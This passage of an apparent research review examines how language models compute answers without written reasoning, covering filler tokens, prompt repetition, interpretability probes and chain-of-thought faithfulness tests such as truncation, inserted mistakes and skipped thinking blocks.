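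This control can also show only a limited amount about task sets, because all four versions of the prompt contained the ten demonstrations, the instruction to give only a number, and the opening "Answer:". Opus 4.5 therefore had a well-established task set every time, and Greenblatt varied only one sentence of framing. The result is good evidence that this sentence adds little, but it doesn't show how much of the 45.2% depends on the demonstrations, or whether filler would still help without them.

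The demonstrations may also have weakened the false promise. They presumably used the same wording as the final question, so the model would already have read ten messages that promised filler but contained none.

### Reading the question twice

A second copy of a question gives the model extra tokens, as filler does, but it also lets the model process each part of the question after seeing the whole. Suppose the prompt contains the apple problem twice. The states for the first "23" cannot reflect anything that follows it, but the states for the second "23" can reflect what happens to the apples and what the model has to find, because the whole problem comes before it.

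Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, designed a task to show the effect of repeating a prompt. The model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th, so on the first reading it processes the names before it reaches the question about position. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 21.3% to 97.3%.

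The effect was smaller but widespread on ordinary benchmarks. Leviathan and colleagues told seven models not to reason and compared one copy of the prompt with two. Across 70 combinations of model and test, including the tasks they designed, repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none, at a fairly lenient threshold (p < 0.1). In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, because with one copy the model processes the options without access to the question. Replacing the second copy with an equal length of dots did not help.

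Repetition may improve preparation as well as computation. One of Leviathan and colleagues' prompts puts the question first and the instruction to reply with a single letter last. When the prompt is repeated, this instruction also comes before the second copy of the question, much as Meiran's arrows came before the face, so the model can have a task set in place when it processes the question again. But Greenblatt put his instructions and demonstrations before the first copy of the question, so repetition could add less preparation, and Opus 4.5 still gained six points.

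Comparing repetition with filler gives a rough idea of how much rereading the question helps. It seems to help Opus 4.5 very little on the competition problems, since the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy. For Qwen3-235B, repetition was three points better than filler. GPT-5.2's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 25.0% to 33.3% with ten copies of the question, but only to 26.2% with filler. Greenblatt did not match the number of tokens between the two methods, so these differences are not precise. They suggest that the strongest models can use almost any extra tokens, while others need tokens that repeat the question.

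Repeating the whole prompt may be unnecessary. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, point out that the last token of a prompt already has access to everything before it, so repeating that token should help least. They repeated only the roughly 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict from the preceding text. For Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 66.9% with no repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with partial repetition. The partial version also included an instruction to pay attention to the repeated tokens, which may have helped by itself. Full repetition lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%.

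Repetition helps much less when a model writes a chain. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points with the default prompt. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking, repetition helped significantly in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no clear difference in the other 22. They expected this, because a chain often starts by restating part of the question. Some of the benefit of an ordinary chain may therefore come from rereading the question, before the model has worked out anything new.

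### What the model computes at the dots

An improvement from filler tokens does not show what the model does at those tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models answered questions with a known intermediate value. For the first task in the table below, the researchers used only facts that the model usually got right when asked about them alone.

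| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unnamed word | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

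The largest gain was on the equations. The prompt defines several variables with meaningless names, and some of the variables are irrelevant to the question. In one example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the answer is twice *cad* minus 29. The model must find the right variables and carry out four operations in order, going from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. It doesn't need to recall any facts. The original version was too hard for Kimi K2, so its figures come from an easier one.

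The small net gain on two facts reflects larger changes in both directions. Filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, so it must also have made dozens of right answers wrong.

Commercial models have shown similar gains on questions that require one fact to look up another. Greenblatt's follow-up study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), reports that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions that chain two facts and from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% with two facts, but only from 5% to 7% with three.

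Brauer and colleagues found no gain when they put the filler before the question. In that position, the model can use the filler to prepare for the task, as people can use the interval between cue and stimulus in a task-switching experiment, but it cannot work on a question it has not yet seen. A benefit that depended only on a task set should therefore have been possible. However, all the prompts contained five demonstrations, so the model may have had little left to prepare.

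In one of DeepSeek V3's middle layers, the position that produces the answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler dots, this fell to 3–4%, and the dots received 13–18%. The dots also attended to the question and to each other, so the model was apparently passing information from the question to the answer through them.

Brauer and colleagues read that information with the logit lens, the method that Bharadwaj applied to a small 3SUM model. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. For tungsten and carbon, the two numbers would be 74 and 6, and the sum 80. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to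 add them.

These readings depend on the particular question. Brauer and colleagues subtracted the average over all the questions in a task, which removes anything the dots hold on every question, including any task set. They then listed the numbers that remained strongest at the dots. In questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the needed value was one of the top two in 85% of cases for one fact and 82% for the equations. For two facts, both values were in the top two in only 35% of cases, compared with 74% for Kimi K2. A second language model that interpreted a longer list found the values in 82–94% of cases across the tasks. It almost never found them when given the list from a different question.

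A model might hold such a number without using it, so the experimenters also swapped stored states between questions. For example, one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, which is 162. The experimenters run both prompts, then replace the stored states for the dots in the Elizabeth prompt with those from the Mozart prompt (the donor). The rest of the Elizabeth prompt, including the question, stays the same.

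This swap pushed the model towards the donor's answer. Across 500 pairs of questions with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. Both questions in a pair belong to the same task, so the swap should have changed nothing if the dots held only a task set. The dots therefore hold results specific to each question, and the model uses them.

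Brauer and colleagues kept the task the same and moved the work on one item. This reverses the design of Hendel and colleagues' task-vector experiment, which used a dummy query to move a task without moving an answer.

They also located that work. They paired questions about two atomic numbers, changing one number and keeping the other. Swapping the states of all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Swapping just the 12 positions where the changed number was readable moved it up by 65, and swapping the other 41 moved it by only 12.

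The swap usually didn't replace the answer. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of the one-fact pairs and 6% of the equation pairs. In the equations, it changed its answer in about 35% of pairs, mostly to one that was wrong for both questions. This limited effect is not surprising, because the model could still attend to the original question, but it means we can't determine from this experiment how much of the 30-point gain on equations passes through the dots.

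The dots do not seem to work like an unwritten chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3's states on 500 equation problems with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with early results in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

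So filler seems to spread a single forward pass over more tokens, which agrees with the theory that it adds width but almost no depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that their comparison is a visual summary of one task and doesn't prove that the two methods use different algorithms.

The tasks were chosen because each has an intermediate value with a simple name. The logit lens could miss computation that does not correspond to a word or number, so the results are less informative about ordinary mathematics problems.

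### When filler cannot use the question

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) repeated the placement test with Claude Opus 4.5 in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using the word "pause" over and over as filler. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the model scored 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. On arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, the corresponding scores were 45.8%, 44.2% and 52.5%. Removing the sentence about filler from the prompt made almost no difference, as in Greenblatt's control.

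For Opus 4.5, the filler has to come after the question, which suggests item-specific computation. But Baherwani and colleagues' tests of the open model Qwen3-235B show that this inference is not reliable in general.

Qwen3-235B answered 57.3% of multiplication problems correctly with no demonstrations. Adding counting tokens as filler after the question raised its accuracy to 60.9%. When the filler tokens were blocked from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, their states could no longer contain any information about the question, yet accuracy was still 60.7%. The gain therefore could not have come from work on the question at those tokens.

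Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or help by moving the answer to a different position. A row of numbers might also prepare the model to write a number. That would be a task set, and demonstrations should then make the filler less useful. With ten demonstrations, counting did stop helping:

| Qwen3-235B, four-digit multiplication | No filler | Counting tokens |
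|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 57.3% | 60.9% |
| Ten demonstrations | 70.3% | 67.9% |

The demonstrations added 13.0 points without filler and 7.0 with it. Filler added 3.6 points without demonstrations and subtracted 2.4 with them, an interaction of −2.4 − 3.6 = −6.0 points. The demonstrations are a much stronger test of preparation than Greenblatt's one sentence, and here they changed the effect of filler.

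The 13 points are also a direct effect of the demonstrations, since the model had to answer at once in both cases. The demonstrations probably help partly by showing the format. A related model, Qwen3.5-397B, went from 0% to 90.6% on the same task with ten demonstrations, which are very unlikely to have taught it multiplication. The exact figures also vary between runs. In other runs, Qwen3-235B scored about 42% without demonstrations and 64% with them, but there too the gain from counting remained when the filler could not attend to the question.

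The kind of filler mattered far more for Qwen3-235B than for Opus 4.5. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, animal names and US states. Without demonstrations, the effects of 100 filler tokens varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the kinds. With two demonstrations, the standard deviation fell to 1.3 points, and all but one kind helped. Several kinds that did the most harm without demonstrations were among the best with five or ten.

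One likely reason is that filler can disturb a task set that nothing else supports. Even after ten demonstrations, lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points. Experimenters who replace a chain of thought with filler therefore have to check that the model is still doing the same task.

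The effect of filler on Qwen3-235B also depended on the task. With ten demonstrations, no kind of filler helped with arithmetic expressions, where accuracy without filler was only 11%, but every kind helped with counting the variables in a piece of code. On the counting task, animal names worked much better than Fibonacci numbers. A probe could predict the correct answer from the model's states at the animal names up to 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for Fibonacci numbers and 20% for guessing. Qwen3-235B therefore probably does some item-specific computation at the filler on this task, although a probe cannot show that the model uses the result.

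### Why the studies disagree

These results range from no effect to a doubling of accuracy. Three of the studies tested DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its accuracy on equations by 30 points. Greenblatt found no clear gain on arithmetic expressions (16.7% to 18.0%) and a gain of only two points on competition problems. Leviathan and colleagues, whose seven models included DeepSeek V3, found no improvement from dots on their benchmarks.

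The studies may have used slightly different releases of the model, but the tasks differ much more. The equations involve small numbers and a few easy operations, and part of the difficulty is finding the relevant variables. The arithmetic expressions have five to seven operations, often including awkward multiplications that DeepSeek V3 may not be able to do in one pass however many tokens it has. Some of Leviathan and colleagues' benchmarks mainly test knowledge, so the model has little to combine using the extra tokens.

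Filler probably helps most when a model can do each part of a problem but does not reliably put the parts together. A model's accuracy without filler is only a rough guide to how much filler will help. Qwen3-235B started at 11% on arithmetic and gained nothing, and GPT-5.5 could hardly improve on the 99.8% that Baherwani and colleagues measured. But Opus 4 gained 14 points from 17% on Greenblatt's two-link questions, while DeepSeek V3 gained only three points from 21% on sums of two facts.

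The prompts also differ. Both Greenblatt and Brauer et al. gave demonstrations in which filler came before a short answer. Leviathan et al.'s example prompts have no demonstrations and tell the model to ignore the dots as irrelevant. The wording may not matter much, since the phrase "distractor tokens" made little difference for Opus 4.5, but the lack of demonstrations could. In Qwen3-235B, the same filler could help or harm depending on whether demonstrations came first.

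Filler tokens can help even without demonstrations. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) gave models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with no demonstrations. The smallest, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained up to 12.4 points, and larger models generally gained less. Greenblatt found the opposite pattern, in which only fairly capable models benefit.

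The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of filler type, amount and test, so some of it may be luck. Jang and colleagues also scored only the probabilities of the answer letters, and filler could shift a small model's probabilities toward one letter without helping it work out the answer. They did not block the filler from attending to the question. Their results are therefore compatible with a gain like Qwen3-235B's on multiplication, which did not depend on the question.

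Results also disagree because researchers cannot always force a model to answer directly. Baherwani and colleagues report that counting tokens raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic from 61.7% to 91.7%, by far the largest gain among their 13 models. But they could not write the start of its reply to force a direct answer, and it reasoned in writing in about 90% of its replies with filler. They discarded those replies, so the 91.7% comes from the few questions it answered directly, which were probably the easier ones. They could force a direct answer from Opus 4.5, and its accuracy on the same task rose from 45.8% to 57.0% with counting, very close to Greenblatt's 46.8% and 58.7%.

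Studies agree well when they use the same model, a similar task and properly forced answers. Most of the models that Leviathan and colleagues tested with dots were from 2024. Two of the models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, also gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests, even with ten demonstrations.

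## Cutting short, corrupting and skipping the chain

Filler removes every written step at once, while other experiments keep some or all of the model's own chain and change part of it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) brought together four methods, still in use, for testing whether a chain is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

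### Four changes to one chain

The paper illustrates the methods with the example of computing 5!. The original three-line chain expands 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, gives the product as 120, and states that as the answer.

| Method | What comes before the answer | Answer in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| No change | All three lines | 120 |
| Early answering | Only the first line | 50 |
| Adding a mistake | The first line, then a second line that gives the product as 100, then the model's own continuation | 100 |
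| Paraphrasing | The same steps in other words ("1 times 2 times 3") | 120 |
| Filler | Rows of dots | 100 |

A model that relies on its written steps would give answers like these.

Lanham and colleagues had an assistant model with 175 billion parameters answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains for each question, averaging only four sentences each. They cut the chains after each sentence and also tried removing them entirely. Even with no chain, the prompt still included "Let's think step by step", so they never removed the instruction to reason.

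For a chain of n sentences, let A(k/n) be the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer after k sentences as after all n. Plotting A against the share of the chain kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. A single number summarises it:

area over the curve = 1 − area under the curve

Suppose the model gives its eventual answer 40% of the time with no chain, 50% with half the chain and 100% with all of it. If straight lines join these points, the area under the first half of the curve is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, and the area under the second half is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The total area under the curve is 0.6, so the area over it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the area over the curve were zero, the chain would never have changed the answer.

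| Questions | Area, chain cut | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
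| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that is right 96% of the time both with and without a chain can change its answer on at most 8% of questions. The area for ARC Easy therefore had to be small.

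The area also measures how much the chain influences the answer, not how much it helps. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed.

Paraphrasing the chain hardly affected accuracy. This is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording, but a paraphrase keeps both the intermediate results and the signs of what the task is, so the result can't distinguish a task set from step-by-step computation. Using dots in place of the chain did not improve accuracy.

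Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often the answer changed when they removed the whole chain. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also gave the same total with and without a chain more often than smaller ones, and every model did so more often on easier sums.

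### What an unchanged answer can mean

Lanham and colleagues take an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* expresses one version of this inference as a formula that gives a score of 1 ("faithful") if the answer changes when three dots replace the chain, and 0 ("unfaithful") if it doesn't.

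One of the algebra questions shows why the inference is uncertain. In an imaginary country, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all people who have at least four. The model's chain repeats the two figures in two sentences, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and then gives the answer option.

Suppose the model already answers 7.2% after the first sentence of the chain. It may have done the multiplication without writing it. If so, it should usually give the same answer with no chain. If it doesn't, the first sentence made a difference. On a harder problem, an opening sentence might contain a result the model needs, but here it only repeats part of the question. It could still help by marking the text as a worked solution to a percentage problem, which would strengthen the model's task set.

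If the model gets the answer without writing the multiplication, it has either guessed from the five options or done some computation specific to the item without writing it down. It is unclear how much the task set helped that computation. Cutting the chain short can't settle this, because the reasoning instruction is always present, and a longer piece of the chain both contains more results and indicates the task more clearly.

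The sums are better evidence, because the model had to write the total itself and could hardly have guessed it. One chain adds 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 in pairs to get 492. A model that also gives 492 without a chain has almost certainly done the addition internally. Larger models did this more often with the same kind of prompt, so the difference probably comes from their ability to add without writing out the steps, not from the instruction.

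We can learn little from the end of the curve, because the model almost always states its conclusion in the last few sentences and then only has to copy the answer.

### What a changed answer can mean

In the television example, the added mistake changes 24% to 20%. The model then calculates that 20% of 30% is 6%, finds that 6% is not an option, and chooses 4.67%. The paper presents this as choosing the option closest to the calculated value, but the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

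The model clearly used the written text and did more than copy a number, since 6% follows from the false 20% but appears nowhere in the question. The 5! example is weaker evidence against copying, because a model that reads "100" and answers 100 may have copied the latest plausible value.

A model can also use text that it doesn't need. The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right without a chain, yet the area was larger for mistakes (0.07) than for cuts (0.02). In some cases, a false sentence probably changed an answer that the model could have found unaided. But the mistakes may not have caused all of the extra changes. The model wrote the rest of each chain afresh, with some randomness, and even two unaltered chains for the same question can end in different answers.

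If inserting a mistake into the chain doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the error. Removing a sentence raises a similar problem. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often write the removed idea again later, so a single deletion can make an important step look unimportant. The paper therefore proposes measuring a sentence's importance by comparing the original chain with chains in which the sentence's content never reappears.

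### Forcing early answers from reasoning models

Current reasoning models usually write a long chain in a separate thinking block before the solution. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut such chains at many points and made DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B choose an answer. They compared these answers with the output of another language model, which read the same partial chain and judged whether the chain had reached a conclusion.

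On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, the forced answers usually matched the final answer even at the beginning of the chain. The model reading the chain could not identify that answer until much later in the chain. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, forced answers started near chance and improved as the chain grew.

Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by the average difference in how fast the forced answers and the reader's judgements improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, where the two improved together. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

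They call the early part of the MMLU chains "performative", because the model keeps writing as if it had not yet settled on an answer. The forced answers were good from the start, so the first few steps can't account for most of the accuracy. The models must have recalled the answers or worked them out internally. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that chains help mainly with mathematics and logic.

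The GPQA result suggests that these models needed something from the chain, but it doesn't show whether they needed the written results or the extra tokens. Boppana and colleagues also used a probe to decide when to stop the chain, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* cites early stopping as evidence that hidden states carry much of the reasoning. But stopping early only shows that the model didn't need the rest of the chain, and on GPQA-Diamond it had already written about 70% of the usual text.

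Interrupting a model can change its answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) stopped Llama-3.1-8B partway through mathematics problems and told it to answer in two or three words if it already knew the answer. They checked 100 problems each from AQuA (the algebra questions that Lanham and colleagues also used), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competition problems).

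| Problems | Same answer, stopped at 50% | Same answer, stopped at 99% | Correct at 50% | Correct at 99% | Correct without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 40% | 81% | 37% | 59% | 38% |
| Cn-k12 | 42% | 88% | 33% | 47% | 24% |
| Olympiad | 28% | 57% | 22% | 33% | 19% |

With 99% of the chain, the model should nearly always have given the same answer as it did without interruption, but on the Olympiad problems it did so only 57% of the time. Two or three words may be too few for some answers. Afzal and colleagues also limited chains to 512 tokens, so some probably ended before reaching an answer. A changed answer when the chain is cut at 50% is therefore weak evidence that the missing half contained necessary steps. Cutting the chain just before its end is a useful control.

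The gains from half a chain are also uncertain. With half a chain, the model scored nine points higher than with no chain on Cn-k12 and three points higher on Olympiad, but no higher on AQuA. The AQuA baseline of 38% is hard to reconcile with the 9.2% that the paper reports for the same model on a larger sample.

### Sentences that change what comes next

A forced answer shows what the model can answer at that point, but not which answer its chain would reach if it continued. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured both. It used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains and ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, it examined one correct and one incorrect chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

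At each sentence in the chain, they made the model answer immediately, 100 times. They also had it rewrite the chain from that point through to a final answer, again 100 times. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared runs that kept it with runs in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning.

The two methods gave different rankings. Calculations changed the forced answers most. When the model could continue, plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", had more effect than calculations. A calculation may be necessary but have little effect when the model can continue, because the model will do it anyway once it has chosen a plan.

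In one problem, the task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. The model begins with a shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which would give 20. That is one too many because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model turns to converting the number to decimal, and it later gets 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits.

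Accuracy after rewriting fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which helped by changing what the model wrote next. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had chosen a better method but had not yet carried it out.

Sentence 13 resembles a task set adopted partway through, since the same method would suit any base-16 number. But the model decided to change method only after starting on this problem, so preparation before the chain might not have produced that decision. The ranking of sentence types is less certain than this example because it is based on only ten problems.

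### Probes before and during the chain

A probe doesn't interrupt the model, but what it detects depends on what it was trained to predict. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the answer itself before the chain began. Afzal and colleagues used probes to predict whether the chain would end in a correct answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sets in which half the chains succeeded, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Before the first word of the chain, their probes' accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 76.4%.

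A model can contain signs that a problem is hard without containing its solution. BERT, a much smaller language model that saw only the text, made the same prediction with 53.5% to 69.1% accuracy. The probes beat it by 1.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and the problems. Afzal and colleagues appear to have picked the best layer by its score on the test problems, which would favour the probes slightly.

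For Llama on the Olympiad problems, reading the whole chain did not improve the probe's prediction, which was 76.4% accurate before the chain and 75.9% after it. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model may have done part of the calculation early. But when they forced it to answer halfway through these chains, only 22% of its answers were correct, which gives little support to their suggestion. The probe may instead have detected how difficult the problems were. On AQuA, the prediction's accuracy did improve, from 60.0% to 69.4%.

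Probes for the final answer give different results on different tasks. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues could predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice early in the chain with a probe that combined information from many tokens, but probes that read a single token did little better than chance. At the start of the chain, predictions were less accurate for smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains, and near chance for the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. This agrees with the effect of model size that Lanham and colleagues found with a different method.

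On the synthetic task that Han and colleagues gave to Qwen3.5-4B, a probe could not read the final answer for most of the chain. At the midpoint, it identified the answer 18.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy was still 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Much of this late success could come from the probe detecting the next word.

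Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions. Their probe predicted the final answer much more accurately than the option the model was about to mention, so the next word can't explain every successful probe. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, and don't know which change reversed the result.

*Why2Speak* (2026) gives another example of a late decision, from a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the model's chain, a probe of its internal states still predicted the choice no better than a text-only method. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 (0.5 is guessing) and reached 0.976 only at the end, when the internal states may have contained information copied from the written explanation.

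A model also does not always use the information a probe finds in it. Mehrafarin and Konstas describe earlier studies in which probes found the correct answer inside models that were writing a wrong one. Other researchers copied internal states from a failed chain into a new run and recovered the correct answer, so the failed chain had contained information that the model did not use successfully.

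Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's activations encode its decision to call an external tool, such as a search function, and whether the model uses that information. Their probe predicted the decision, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then steered the model along the direction associated with the decision, which reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the chain often justified the new choice.

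So the steered direction can affect the decision, at least in some models. But strong steering can impose a decision that the model would normally have reached in another way. Deciding whether to call a tool is also partly a choice of method, so predicting that decision early is different from predicting the answer to a calculation.

### Skipping the thinking block

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made the model skip its thinking. They started its reply with a thinking block that contained only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closed the block, and let the model continue. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

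Without a limit on length, the model used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens when it skipped the thinking block. With one attempt per problem, skipping the block left accuracy about the same on two sets of formal proofs and lowered it on the other five sets, which covered mathematics and programming. The gap narrowed when the model had several attempts.

Ma and colleagues then gave both methods similar token budgets. When the model reached its limit, they closed any open thinking block and wrote "Final Answer:" to force an answer. With about 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking block and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking generally gave better results on a single attempt.

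A small budget affects the two methods differently. It may be enough for a short solution but cut a long search before it gets anywhere. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same effect on MMMU, a set of questions that include images:

| Thinking budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 68.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
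| 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |

A model whose chain is interrupted after 1,024 tokens of thinking does worse than one that skips thinking. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) also reports that skipping thinking gave better results at every matched token budget it tested. These comparisons help in choosing how to run a model on limited tokens, but they don't show that written steps are unnecessary.

A model that skips the thinking block can still write its steps in the solution. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a competition problem, the task is to find xy given that x and y are both greater than 1 and logₓ(yˣ) = log_y(x⁴ʸ) = 10. With thinking, the model wrote 6,099 tokens, including a long attempt to find a numerical solution. Without thinking, it still wrote 373 tokens, although the prompt also told it to give the answer directly.

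Those 373 tokens contain a complete derivation. The model rewrote the conditions as logₓ(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y). Since these logarithms are reciprocals, it then got 10/x = 2y/5, which gives xy = 25. This is ordinary step-by-step computation, without the search that came first in the longer version.

Similarly, the model did equally well on the formal proofs without the thinking block, but a proof is itself a series of written steps. On the programming problems, skipping the block did not reduce the token count much, perhaps because the model moved some of its reasoning into the solution. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) used the same method with other models and allowed them up to 10,000 tokens after the empty block.

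The filled-in sentence may also change the model's task set, from searching for a method to presenting a solution. Measuring the direct effect of that change would again require forcing an answer, this time immediately after the empty block.

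## A test that varies task set and steps separately

Most of the experiments so far change either a model's task set or the text before its answer, and let the other change too. Greenblatt's two-by-two control independently varied one sentence of framing and a row of filler tokens, so it had no written steps to compare.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, an April 2026 position paper by Wenshuo Wang, proposes rules for a more decisive experiment. The rules are useful here, although none of the explanations Wang compares is a task set.

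### Wang's three hypotheses

Wang's preferred hypothesis is that a model reasons mainly through a series of hidden states, and that the visible chain shows only part of this reasoning. A rival hypothesis is that the model reasons through the visible text, in which case changing the meaning of a step should change the answer. The null hypothesis is that a chain helps only because the model does more computation in sequence, whatever form that takes.

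According to Wang, an experiment can distinguish between these hypotheses only if it meets three conditions. It must change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation separately. Each change needs a control that uses the same amount of computation. The experimenter must also say beforehand which result would count against which hypothesis.

The smallest design that meets these conditions has six versions of the task. The first is a baseline. The second changes the meaning of the text, and the third only adds text of the same length without the relevant content. The fourth changes the hidden states in a chosen way, and the fifth applies a sham change to them. The sixth adds computation without targeting the text or the hidden states.

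Wang also compared the hypotheses on three open models. For each hypothesis, Wang chose the best of several methods, such as steering for hidden states and repeated sampling for computation, and compared their accuracy at equal cost. The comparison used generated tasks and standard benchmarks:

| Kind of task | Benchmark | Best methods | Lead on generated tasks | Lead on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
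| Ordinary | GSM8K-Platinum (word problems) | Hidden states | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Visible plan required | HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | Visible text | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Search needed | MATH (competition problems) | More computation | 3.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Mixed | HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |

In each of the first three rows, the same method won for all three models. But the kind of task partly determined which method won. Methods that write good plans have an advantage on tasks that require a visible plan. The "ordinary" row is the most informative, and the leads in it are small.

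A task set could also explain some of the hidden-state methods' success. Wang defines the relevant states as those that carry "intermediate task-relevant commitments". For the apple problem, such a commitment might be "this is a two-step sum", which applies to any problem of that type, or "3 apples are left", which is half of the solution.

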